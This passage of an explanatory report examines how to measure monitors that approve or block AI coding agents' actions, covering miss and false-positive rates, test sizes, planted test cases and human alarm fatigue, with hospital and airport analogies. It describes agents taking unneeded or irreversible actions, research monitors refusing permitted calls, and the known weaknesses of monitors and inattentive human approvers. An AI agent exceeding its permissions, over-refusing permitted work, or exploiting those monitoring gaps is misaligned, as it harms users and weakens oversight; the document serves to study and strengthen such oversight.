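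Beno's company sells a product of this kind, and the test actions are synthetic. Models wrote the examples from the same rulebook used to label the test, so part of the gain comes from telling the monitor how the test would be marked. Still, an operator can and probably should do the same with its own policy.

Beno's results also show how much the unit of counting matters. With the short rules, Jev's false-positive rate was 2.5% per rule verdict but 30.6% per action, because 23 rules applied to each action and a single wrong match was enough to interrupt it.

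A monitor can achieve a miss rate of zero by malfunctioning. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a monitor allows an operation when the user has permission for it and blocks the identical operation when the user does not. One small model, asked to explain its decisions in a structured format, blocked all 80 forbidden operations. But in 58 of those cases, the software blocked the operation by default because it could not read the model's answer. Because of the same fault, only 10 of 80 permitted operations went ahead. When Jing and colleagues forced the model to produce readable answers, 71 permitted operations went ahead and still no forbidden ones did.

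Jing and colleagues also tried adding a second reviewer to a good one, using public examples of access-control policies. The second reviewer corrected the first one's only wrong approval among 448 forbidden requests, but it vetoed another 171 of the 767 permitted ones. If 1 in 1,000 requests were forbidden, as might be the case in real use, adding it would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least as bad as about 100,000 false positives. This figure is very rough because it rests on a single corrected error, but the second reviewer would have to be far better to be worth adding.

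Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) take severity into account in *Ajar*. They gave monitors tool calls that a task did not need, each weighted from 1, for harmless reading, to 27, for irreversible actions that affect money or other people. Auto mode allowed 54% of these calls by count but 30% by weight, so it was stricter about the more dangerous ones. Four research systems allowed only 8% to 13% by weight, but they refused 5% to 40% of a shared set of calls that the agent was entitled to make, while auto mode refused at most 2.5%. The percentages allowed are not miss rates in the usual sense, because an unneeded call, such as checking an account balance, may do no harm.

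The two errors do not always trade off against each other. Progent, one of the four research systems, narrows an agent's permissions as a task proceeds. In one configuration it allowed 10% of unneeded calls by weight, and agents completed as many tasks with it as without it.

The settings of whole products can be compared in the same way. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) switched nine security mechanisms on and off in six coding tools. Letting the agent skip confirmations raised both the share of tasks completed and the share of attacks that succeeded. Cutting off the network lowered both, while a list of forbidden commands lowered only the share of successful attacks.

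*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measures the drawbacks of restricting AI agents. Under the strictest policy, the success rate fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and the cost per task rose by up to 167%. These figures are useful for budgeting, but the test does not count the harm that the restrictions prevent.

### How many harmful cases a test needs

An operator's agents, users and projects will differ from those in any benchmark, so the operator needs harmful cases from its own setting. It also needs more of them than most tests contain. Auto mode missed 9 of Anthropic's 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30% for the miss rate.

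To estimate a miss rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, a team needs roughly this many harmful cases:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Estimating a miss rate of 17% to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 217 harmful actions. Estimating it to within 2 points takes about 1,355. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, an operator would see 217 harmful ones in about 217,000 actions, and someone would have to recognise every one of them.

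Comparing two monitors takes even more cases. Suppose tuning raises the miss rate from 17% to 22%. If the team tests each version on a separate set, it needs about 980 harmful cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Testing both versions on the same cases usually requires far fewer, which is a strong reason to do it.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If 217 cases come from a few dozen tasks, one misunderstanding can produce several misses at once, and the true uncertainty is larger. Statisticians often correct for this by multiplying the required number of cases by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of cases per task and *r* measures how alike their outcomes are. With five cases per task and a correlation of 0.5, the team would need about 650 cases. Beno and Sharma and colleagues handle the problem by resampling whole groups of related cases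 when they calculate their intervals.

### Planting test cases among real ones

Airports have the same difficulty, because luggage almost never contains a bomb. A screener looks at an X-ray image and either clears the bag or sends it for a second search. To find out how many threats screeners miss, many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener notices it, and gives the screener feedback.

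*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the planted images. Earlier studies had found rates of about 80% to 90%. But 51 screeners who rated 600 of the images judged 34% of them unrealistic, for instance because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no attacker would leave it. The share judged unrealistic was 65% for images with a weapon among loose items in a tray and 8% for those with a weapon in a bag.

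Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. These images could have raised the hit rate by at most about six percentage points, since even if screeners caught all of them, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. Real threats could still be harder to find than the realistic images, because attackers try to hide them.

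Planting images also changes the miss rate it is meant to measure. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and planted images make them less rare, so screeners may be more alert than they would be without the system. That is a benefit as long as the planting continues. Many airports also send screeners with low hit rates for more training. Screeners who do better on planted images tend to do better on a certification test, which suggests that the method is more reliable for comparing screeners than for estimating the share of real threats they miss.

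An operator of AI agents could plant invented harmful actions in the stream its monitor reviews and use software to discard each one, whatever the monitor decides. Security teams already test their detection rules in a similar way. Planting could produce the 217 cases in a week, and it tests the monitor as it runs in practice, including anyone who answers its prompts. The planted cases should be few enough not to add much to those people's workload.

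The weaknesses are the same as at airports. A monitor may catch invented actions because they look tidier than real ones or lack a believable history. Invented actions also cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought of. If engineers adjust the monitor until it catches the planted cases, its score will rise even if it is no better at catching real ones. The operator should therefore hide some cases from the engineers and replace the set regularly.

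### Reviewing allowed actions at random

Random review can find harm that nobody imagined, because it uses real work. Reviewers draw a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed and check each one carefully, but they need a large sample to find rare harm. If 1 allowed action in 10,000 is harmful, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is 1 − 0.9999^*n*, which reaches 95% at about 30,000 actions. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take 250 hours.

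Even reading a large sample of allowed actions gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate. Suppose the monitor allowed 100,000 actions and correctly blocked 40 harmful ones, and reviewers find 3 harmful actions in a sample of 30,000 allowed actions. The best estimate is 10 misses in total, for a miss rate of 20%. But the sample could by chance contain 3 misses if the total were anywhere from 3 to about 26, so the miss rate could be as low as 7% or as high as 39%.

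Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly condemn 1 harmless action in 1,000, they will report about 30 false misses along with the 3 real ones, so a second reviewer should check every reported miss. Harm that reviewers overlook is harder to correct for. If they notice only 70% of harmful actions, they need to read about 43,000 actions to have the same 95% chance of finding one.

Reviewers can save a great deal of work by reading the more suspicious actions first. Suppose a second model ranks the allowed actions by how suspicious they look, and the top 5% contain 80% of the misses. One action in 625 in that group is then harmful, and about 1,900 reviews give a 95% chance of finding one. To estimate the total number of misses, the operator has to weight each miss found by how thinly reviewers sampled its group. If they read a tenth of the suspicious actions and a thousandth of the rest,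 a miss in the first group counts as 10 and one in the second as 1,000. The operator cannot skip the second group, because it contains the harmful actions that both models consider safe.

### Replaying past incidents

An operator can also test its current monitor on harmful actions from its records, as OpenAI did with the monitor it built for long runs. These cases are real, some are serious, and the operator can reuse them after every change. An operator with few incidents of its own can use incidents from others. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes a benchmark of 69 tasks based on publicly documented failures, drawn from sources such as incident reports, news stories and vulnerability records.

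The main bias is that people can replay only the harm they noticed. If an earlier version of the monitor caught most of the recorded incidents, the set will make any later version that works in a similar way look better than it is. Developers also tend to fix whatever caused an incident, so a monitor may pass the replay without being any better at catching new kinds of harm. The record also has to include what the monitor could have seen at the time. A deletion may look harmless in a replay if the folder it emptied no longer exists.

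Replay works best for comparing two versions of a monitor. Jing and colleagues recommend checking how the decision on each request changes, because totals can hide losses. In five of their six test runs, switching to a more reliable answer format led the monitor to allow some permitted requests it had previously blocked and block others it had previously allowed.

Small differences between versions may be due to chance. If the versions disagree on three incidents and the new one misses all three, two equally good monitors would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time. It takes six disagreements, all in the same direction, to bring that chance below 5%. An operator should also replay each incident several times, because a monitor's verdicts can vary between runs. When Sharma and colleagues resubmitted identical calls to auto mode, 4% to 5% of its verdicts changed. Someone should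 investigate any serious incident that the old version caught and the new one missed, whatever the statistics show.

The three methods work best together. Planted cases can supply enough data for a narrow interval, random review can reveal kinds of harm missing from the planted set, and replay can show whether the monitor has stopped catching something since an update.

### What to report about a monitor

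A report on a monitor should give both error rates, the data behind each one and its confidence interval. It should also state how many actions were never reviewed and how severe the misses were. For the lenient monitor of the running example, with some invented details, it might look like this:

| Measure | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.4% (95% interval 0.36% to 0.44%) | 99,900 harmless actions from real use |
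| Miss rate | 20% (13% to 29%) | 100 planted harmful actions |
| Never reviewed | 60% of all actions | 150,000 file reads and edits, besides the 100,000 actions reviewed |
| Misses, easily undone | 18 of 70 | Same planted actions |
| Misses, costly to undo | 2 of 18 | Same planted actions |
| Misses, irreversible | 0 of 12 | Same planted actions |

Readers can use these figures to work out how many false positives the monitor causes for each harmful action it stops, at whatever base rate seems realistic. The third row means that the true miss rate may be above 20%. For example, if a tenth of all harmful actions were among the unreviewed reads and edits, it would be 28%.

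The 12 actions in the last row are too few to show that the monitor rarely misses irreversible actions. A monitor that missed 22% of them would still catch all 12 about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1%, the operator would need to test it on 299 irreversible actions without a miss.

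## Experiments on how people respond to frequent alerts

Planted cases can test people as well as monitors. For its August 2026 study, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding task in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the dangerous command did no damage.

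The testers refused 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a person clicking through prompts is a poor backup for it.

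Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains some of this drop, but people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may contain more careless testers. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. Even if shorter sessions had kept every tester at 17%, about five out of six dangerous commands would still have gone through.

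### Limits of the tester study

The testers were not working on their own projects. Someone who is paid to finish a task in an environment built for a study has little to lose from a bad command and may reasonably assume that nothing there matters. Developers protecting their own work might refuse commands more often. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

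A more serious gap is that Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless prompts. A tester who refused every prompt would have caught every dangerous command and been counted as a success. The rate of false refusals would also help explain why testers missed dangerous commands. If they also refused 13.6% of harmless prompts, they were not distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones at all. If they refused only 1%, they could tell the two apart to some extent but needed a great deal of evidence before objecting. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If testers refused harmless prompts at that rate throughout, they were nearly six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one early in a session, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts.

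The swapped command also had no connection with the agent's work, which should make it easier to catch, both for a model that reads every command and for a person who reads any of them. Real overeager actions tend to arise from the user's request, and Ji and colleagues found that auto mode does worse when the request is ambiguous. The study is good evidence that people often approve prompts without reading them, but weaker evidence of how well a person or the model would handle a plausible mistake.

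### Matching responses to an alarm's record

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none.

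Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell which alarms are true. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true and a person answers 25 of the 100 at random. On average, that person misses about 19 true alarms and answers about 19 false ones, for a total of about 38 errors. Ignoring every alarm would produce 25. If a missed alarm is ten times as bad as a needless response, answering every alarm is the best of the three strategies, with 75 weighted errors compared with about 206 for matching and 250 for ignoring them all.

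In the running example, the same habit would leave most of the harmful actions unstopped. If a person acted on 1.2% of the strict monitor's alerts, matching its precision, they would stop about 1 of the 95 harmful actions it flagged. With the lenient monitor, whose precision is 16.7%, they would stop about 13 of 80. Both precisions are lower than any that Bliss and colleagues tested, and a person who reads the alerts can do better than chance at choosing which to act on. Still, when people match their response rate to a monitor's precision, lower precision makes each alert less likely to be real and also leads people to answer fewer of them.

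### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

People comply with an alarm by acting when it sounds, and rely on it by carrying on with other work when it is silent. False alarms should weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether each type of error affects only that one behavior.

In one experiment, 32 students kept a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some arithmetic to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge went out of its safe range, and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 of these failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alarms were therefore right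 60% of the time, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in detecting failures (higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time when a true alarm sounded | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

The students with many false alarms did worse than those with no alarm. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms but took four times as long to respond to them as the group with the perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms. False alarms reduced reliance too. When the alarm was silent, these students steered worse than the group with the perfect alarm, although silence was equally trustworthy for both. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people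 notice false alarms so readily that they come to distrust the whole system. Misses, by contrast, did not slow anyone's response when an alarm sounded.

These results support the case for fewer false alerts, but each group had only eight students, and Dixon and colleagues dropped one from the miss-prone group for unusually poor steering. More importantly, the students caught about 95% of the failures that the miss-prone alarm let through, because the needle stayed out of range for at least 18 seconds and they knew they had to watch it. An automated approver usually has no such backup, since the developer may be working on something else when the approver allows a deletion, and the files can be gone within a second.

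Other experiments have found that misses do more harm than false alarms. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), pilots complied less as an alerting system produced more false alarms, but they did better at their other task, and the miss-prone systems appeared to be the harmful ones. Whether false alarms or misses do more harm seems to depend on what else people have to do and how easily they can check for themselves.

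### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

The best evidence against the idea that false alerts teach people to ignore true ones comes from air traffic controllers at work. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts at five US control centres. These alerts warn a controller that two aircraft may come too close, and 47% of them were false. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or answer them later, and they had no more cases of aircraft coming too close.

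The controllers probably responded differently from the students because watching the aircraft is their main task. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert sounded, so an alert mostly repeated something they already knew. The students' alarms pulled them away from a different task. Controllers may also tolerate false conflict alerts more readily, since these often concern two aircraft that really are fairly close. Precision alone cannot explain the difference, because about half of the controllers' alerts were true, and Bliss and colleagues found that students answered only about half of such alarms.

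Five centres are too few to rule out other explanations, such as more experienced controllers or simpler traffic at the centres with more false alerts. A rate of 47% was also not especially high. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US en-route centres were nuisances. However, they based this partly on whether controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller ignored could have counted as a nuisance. OpenAI's use of past approvals to identify harmless requests has the same weakness. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months to be false. Controllers who still respond to alerts when half are true may stop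 responding when only two in 315 are.

A developer who follows every step of a change to a live database is in much the same position as a controller. Someone who starts an agent, turns to other work and then gets a prompt about a command they haven't been following is more like the students, and it would be unwise to expect them to respond like a controller.

### Missing what is rare

People also overlook dangerous things because they are rare, even when there is no alarm to distrust. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with visual searches, in which people look for a target among other objects. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications, reports that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40% with no other change. People can still tell targets from other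 objects about as well, but they require more evidence before reporting one and stop looking sooner. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices, so professional training alone does not explain why the controllers did well.

Data from a luggage-screening game suggest that people miss even more items when those items are very rare. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the running example, 0.1% of an agent's actions are harmful, and any particular kind of harm is rarer than that.

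Feedback seems to cause much of the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and diseased blood cells in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only if they were told after each answer whether they were right. People who are repeatedly told that "nothing there" was correct come to expect nothing. Permission prompts give uneven feedback of this kind, because harmless commands visibly work at once, while the damage from harmful ones often appears late.

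The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. The bursts made people more willing to report a target, which is similar to lowering a monitor's threshold. More recently, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planted targets with feedback also reduced misses.

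Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that some of these misses happen because people who rarely see a target answer so quickly that they press the wrong key, and that they miss far fewer if they can correct themselves. A coding agent could give users the same chance by waiting a few seconds after approval before it runs an irreversible command. The delay would add little inconvenience, but it would not help someone who had never read the prompt.

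### Habituation to security warnings

Habituation is a weaker response to something a person has met repeatedly, and it happens even if every warning is true. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further with later exposures. This does not prove that people had stopped heeding the warnings, because a familiar picture takes less effort to recognise.

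Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for longer and also measured what they did. Over a five-day working week, brain scans and eye tracking showed that attention to warnings declined, with at least a partial recovery between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the private data each app requested. They heeded these warnings much less by the end, but the decline was much smaller among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

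The overnight recovery suggests that breaks help, and that the number of prompts in a day may matter more than the total over a career. Changing a prompt's appearance may also help, but it only draws attention to the prompt. A developer still has to work out whether the command is dangerous, and will soon learn that prompts are nearly always harmless even when they look different.

Prompts from other software can also make people pay less attention to an agent's alerts. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments, two of them in the field, on how habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings that look similar. This can happen even when people consciously know the difference. If an agent asks for permission to delete a database in the same box it uses to announce a finished test, users may ignore its most important prompt, regardless of the monitor's false-positive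 rate.

### What fewer prompts would change

These experiments point to separate causes of inattention. Vance and colleagues studied repetition. Bliss and colleagues and Dixon and colleagues studied alarms that were often false, in settings where real alarms were also common. The visual-search experiments studied rare dangers that no alarm signalled. A person approving an agent's commands usually faces repetition, false alarms and rare danger at once, and reducing the number of prompts affects each differently.

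The table applies several ways of reducing prompts to the 100,000 actions of the running example, of which 100 are harmful.

| What the person reviews | Prompts | Harmful actions among them | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| A random half | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% |
| All but nine-tenths of the harmless actions | 10,090 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Actions the strict monitor flags | 8,095 | 95 | 1.2% |
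| Actions the lenient monitor flags | 480 | 80 | 16.7% |

Reviewing a random half of the actions reduces repetition but leaves precision unchanged, and half of the harmful actions go ahead unseen. Exempting actions that are certain to be harmless, for instance because they run in a well-designed sandbox, reduces repetition and raises precision while still sending every harmful action for review. The lenient monitor helps the person stay attentive the most, but they never see 20 of the harmful actions.

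Precision can stay low even when prompts are few. Suppose a developer's agent takes 500 actions a day, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The lenient monitor would show the developer about two false alerts a day and one real alert every 25 days, for a precision of about 2%. Two prompts a day are too few to cause much habituation within a session, but the developer would still learn that alerts are nearly always wrong.

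Giving the monitor better evidence, such as a record of what a command changed, could raise its precision. The company could also plant invented dangerous commands so that danger is less rare. With one planted command a day, about a third of this developer's prompts should be refused. The added prompts would register on an interruption score as a 50% increase in interruptions, even if they kept the developer alert enough to catch the real dangerous command.

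Anthropic's study cannot separate these causes, because each harmless prompt a tester saw was another repetition, another false alert and further evidence that danger was rare. An experiment could vary the number of prompts and the share of dangerous ones independently, and also record how often testers refused harmless prompts. If testers who saw ten prompts with one dangerous command did no better than testers who saw a hundred with ten, repetition would matter less than companies assume, and cutting the number of prompts would help little unless it also raised the share of dangerous ones.

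### Whether agents weaken the people who oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem goes beyond fatigue, because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging each step as an expert, keeping track of the plan and anticipating what might go wrong. Because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice at the task and knows less about its current state, and so becomes less able to judge the next step. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine becomes more capable.

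They also describe a feedback loop. Developers train models on human feedback and often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how rarely users object. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review harder. In the testers' results, counting each approval as a success would have rewarded about 83% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and 95% of those shown late.

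The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for inattention. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and on developers' accounts of their own experience. The testers' refusal rate fell within a single session, too quickly for a loss of skill to explain it, and Vance and colleagues found that attention partly recovered overnight. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop, which is a prediction about training, as a potential risk.

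They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas the user of an agent has to authorise actions while the plan is changing, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. To the objection that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem, they agree that these would help, but argue that tired people may not read them and that a fluent explanation can increase trust in a wrong action.

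If attention is scarce, people could review only the decisions that matter most, as Mitchell and colleagues also recommend. They would define in advance what an agent may do alone, leave checks that need no judgement to software, and group related actions for review together. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, so a person asked to approve only those would see about 800 prompts in 100,000 actions and could spend several minutes on some of them.

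But people who review less also get less practice, which is the problem Bainbridge identified. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want overseers to regularly do some of the underlying work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks. For important decisions, they suggest deliberately making approval harder, for example by asking people to record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. Users may dislike this, since early evidence suggests that people prefer systems that let them rely on the AI too much. A company that judged its prompts by user satisfaction would therefore probably remove the effective ones.

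Mitchell and colleagues also propose measuring the overseers. If people spend less and less time on each review but approve as much as before, they may have stopped reading, and planted errors can test this directly. An employer could take a missed error as a sign that someone needs a break or a different task. The employer could also use the same records to rate employees, and Mitchell and colleagues warn about both the surveillance and the likelihood that people will learn to satisfy the measure.

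## Hospital alarms: counts, reductions and patient outcomes

Hospitals have tried for decades to reduce the number of alarms without missing emergencies. A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It raises an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or when its software detects an abnormal rhythm, and a nurse then decides whether the patient needs help.

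### How many alarms there are and how few need action

Drew, Harris and colleagues logged every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

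The team then checked all 12,671 alarms that signaled one of six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads, caused 45% of the 12,671. Discharging that patient would have cut the count by almost half with no change to any monitor, so a drop in alarms after a new policy may have little to do with the policy.

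A true alarm may not need action either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly heart rhythm, only 12 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. All 12 were life-threatening. These counts exclude one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found that the share of alarms needing attention ranged from under 1% to 36% across hospital settings.

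Some alarms stay in use after the reason for them is gone. A third of the alarms that Drew and colleagues logged were for extra heartbeats. Doctors used to suppress these with drugs, until a 1989 trial linked the drugs to more deaths than a placebo. Before then, even an accurate alarm may have led to a harmful treatment.

Drew and colleagues checked only alarms that went off, so their study gives no miss rate. Seventeen of their patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest, and checking whether the monitor had raised an alarm before each one would have been a first step toward estimating that rate.

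### Do needless alarms slow nurses down?

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children. They measured how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and compared this with the number of needless alarms for the same child in the previous two hours.

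| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation for this pattern. Nurses may be busier when a child's monitor sounds often, and the study was too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness. A nurse who has just found a loose sensor also has good reason not to hurry back. Most alarms sent the nurse a text message with only the room number and the word "monitor", so the child's recent history was one of the few clues available.

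In 2017, Bonafide and colleagues published a larger study from the same hospital, based on 551 hours of video of 100 children. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. But Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses reached the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average, and suggests that they were good at predicting which ones mattered. Nurses responded faster to lethal rhythms and when no family member was at the bedside, and a little more slowly with each hour of a shift. The hospital's summary does not list earlier needless alarms among the factors linked to response time.

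The one-minute average may understate nurses' response times. In the 2015 study, an alarm counted as needing action if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. If a nurse arrives after ten minutes and the child has recovered, reviewers may well class the alarm as not needing action. If the 2017 study used the same definition, its average would have tended to exclude slow responses.

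Studies of adults have found smaller effects. On one ward that Paine and colleagues describe, nurses took 58 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to reach those with the fewest, but the number of false alarms made no clear difference. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025), Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms within 11 seconds, and an extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to that time. For low-severity alarms, fewer than five extra alarms an hour added a second. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to the alarms marked as urgent, although confirming an alarm does not necessarily mean helping the patient.

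### Alarm-related deaths and the accreditation goal

In April 2013 the Joint Commission (2013), which accredits US hospitals, warned that alarm fatigue was putting patients at serious risk. It cited more than 560 alarm-related deaths in a federal database over four years. According to ECRI's (2013) summary of the warning, the Commission's own database held 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012. Of these, 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. Hospitals under-report such events, so the true number is higher.

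Not all of these deaths are evidence for having fewer alarms. ECRI lists the main contributing factors as missing or inadequate alarm systems, wrong settings, alarms that staff could not hear in some areas, and alarms wrongly turned off. Missing alarms mean too little warning. When a nurse has turned an alarm off, too many alarms may also be to blame, since constant noise is a common reason for doing so. The totals do not break the deaths down by cause.

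The Joint Commission then made alarm safety a national goal and gave accredited hospitals until 2016 to develop policies for managing alarms. That goal is now part of the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) reports that the new chapter added no requirements. A hospital must identify its most important alarms, considering the risk to patients if nobody responds and whether the alarm adds needlessly to the noise. It must also have written policies on suitable settings, when staff may disable an alarm, and who may change its limits or turn it off.

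The goal sensibly sets no target for the number of alarms, since a hospital could meet such a target by turning monitors off. But it also does not require hospitals to measure missed emergencies, so a hospital can comply without knowing whether its changes made patients safer.

### How hospitals have cut alarms

Removing duplicates is the safest way to reduce alarms. On the monitors that Drew and colleagues studied, a slow heartbeat could set off both a "heart rate" alarm and a "bradycardia" alarm at the same limit, so silencing one loses no information. Whalen and colleagues (2014) removed duplicate and low-priority alarm sounds on a cardiac unit and also widened some alarm limits. Paine and colleagues report that audible alarms fell by 89%, but part of that reduction came from making the monitors less sensitive.

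Hospitals do not always agree on which alarms are uninformative. Whalen and colleagues gave accelerated ventricular rhythm the highest alarm priority so that nurses would look at it. Drew and colleagues criticised this because guidelines recommend no treatment for that rhythm. Their own hospital silenced the alarm, which had sounded 4,361 times in a month and never accompanied an emergency call for an arrest. Those soundings made up only about 1% of the month's audible alarms.

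Better signals reduce false alarms without hiding real emergencies. In one randomised trial in Paine and colleagues' review, disposable wires produced 29% fewer lost-signal alarms than reusable ones. Better software could have a larger effect. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart that Drew and colleagues examined, a heartbeat was clearly visible in at least one of the seven available leads, so a monitor that used all seven could have avoided most of them. Similarly, an approver for agents makes fewer mistakes when it can see what a command changed.

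#### Waiting before sounding

Görges and colleagues (2009) proposed a short delay before an alarm sounds, so that brief disturbances can pass. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 oxygen-monitor alarms lasted 30 seconds or less (*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, 2026). Drew and colleagues cite an analysis of recorded data in which lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds would have removed 70% of alarms, but the analysis had no data on patient outcomes.

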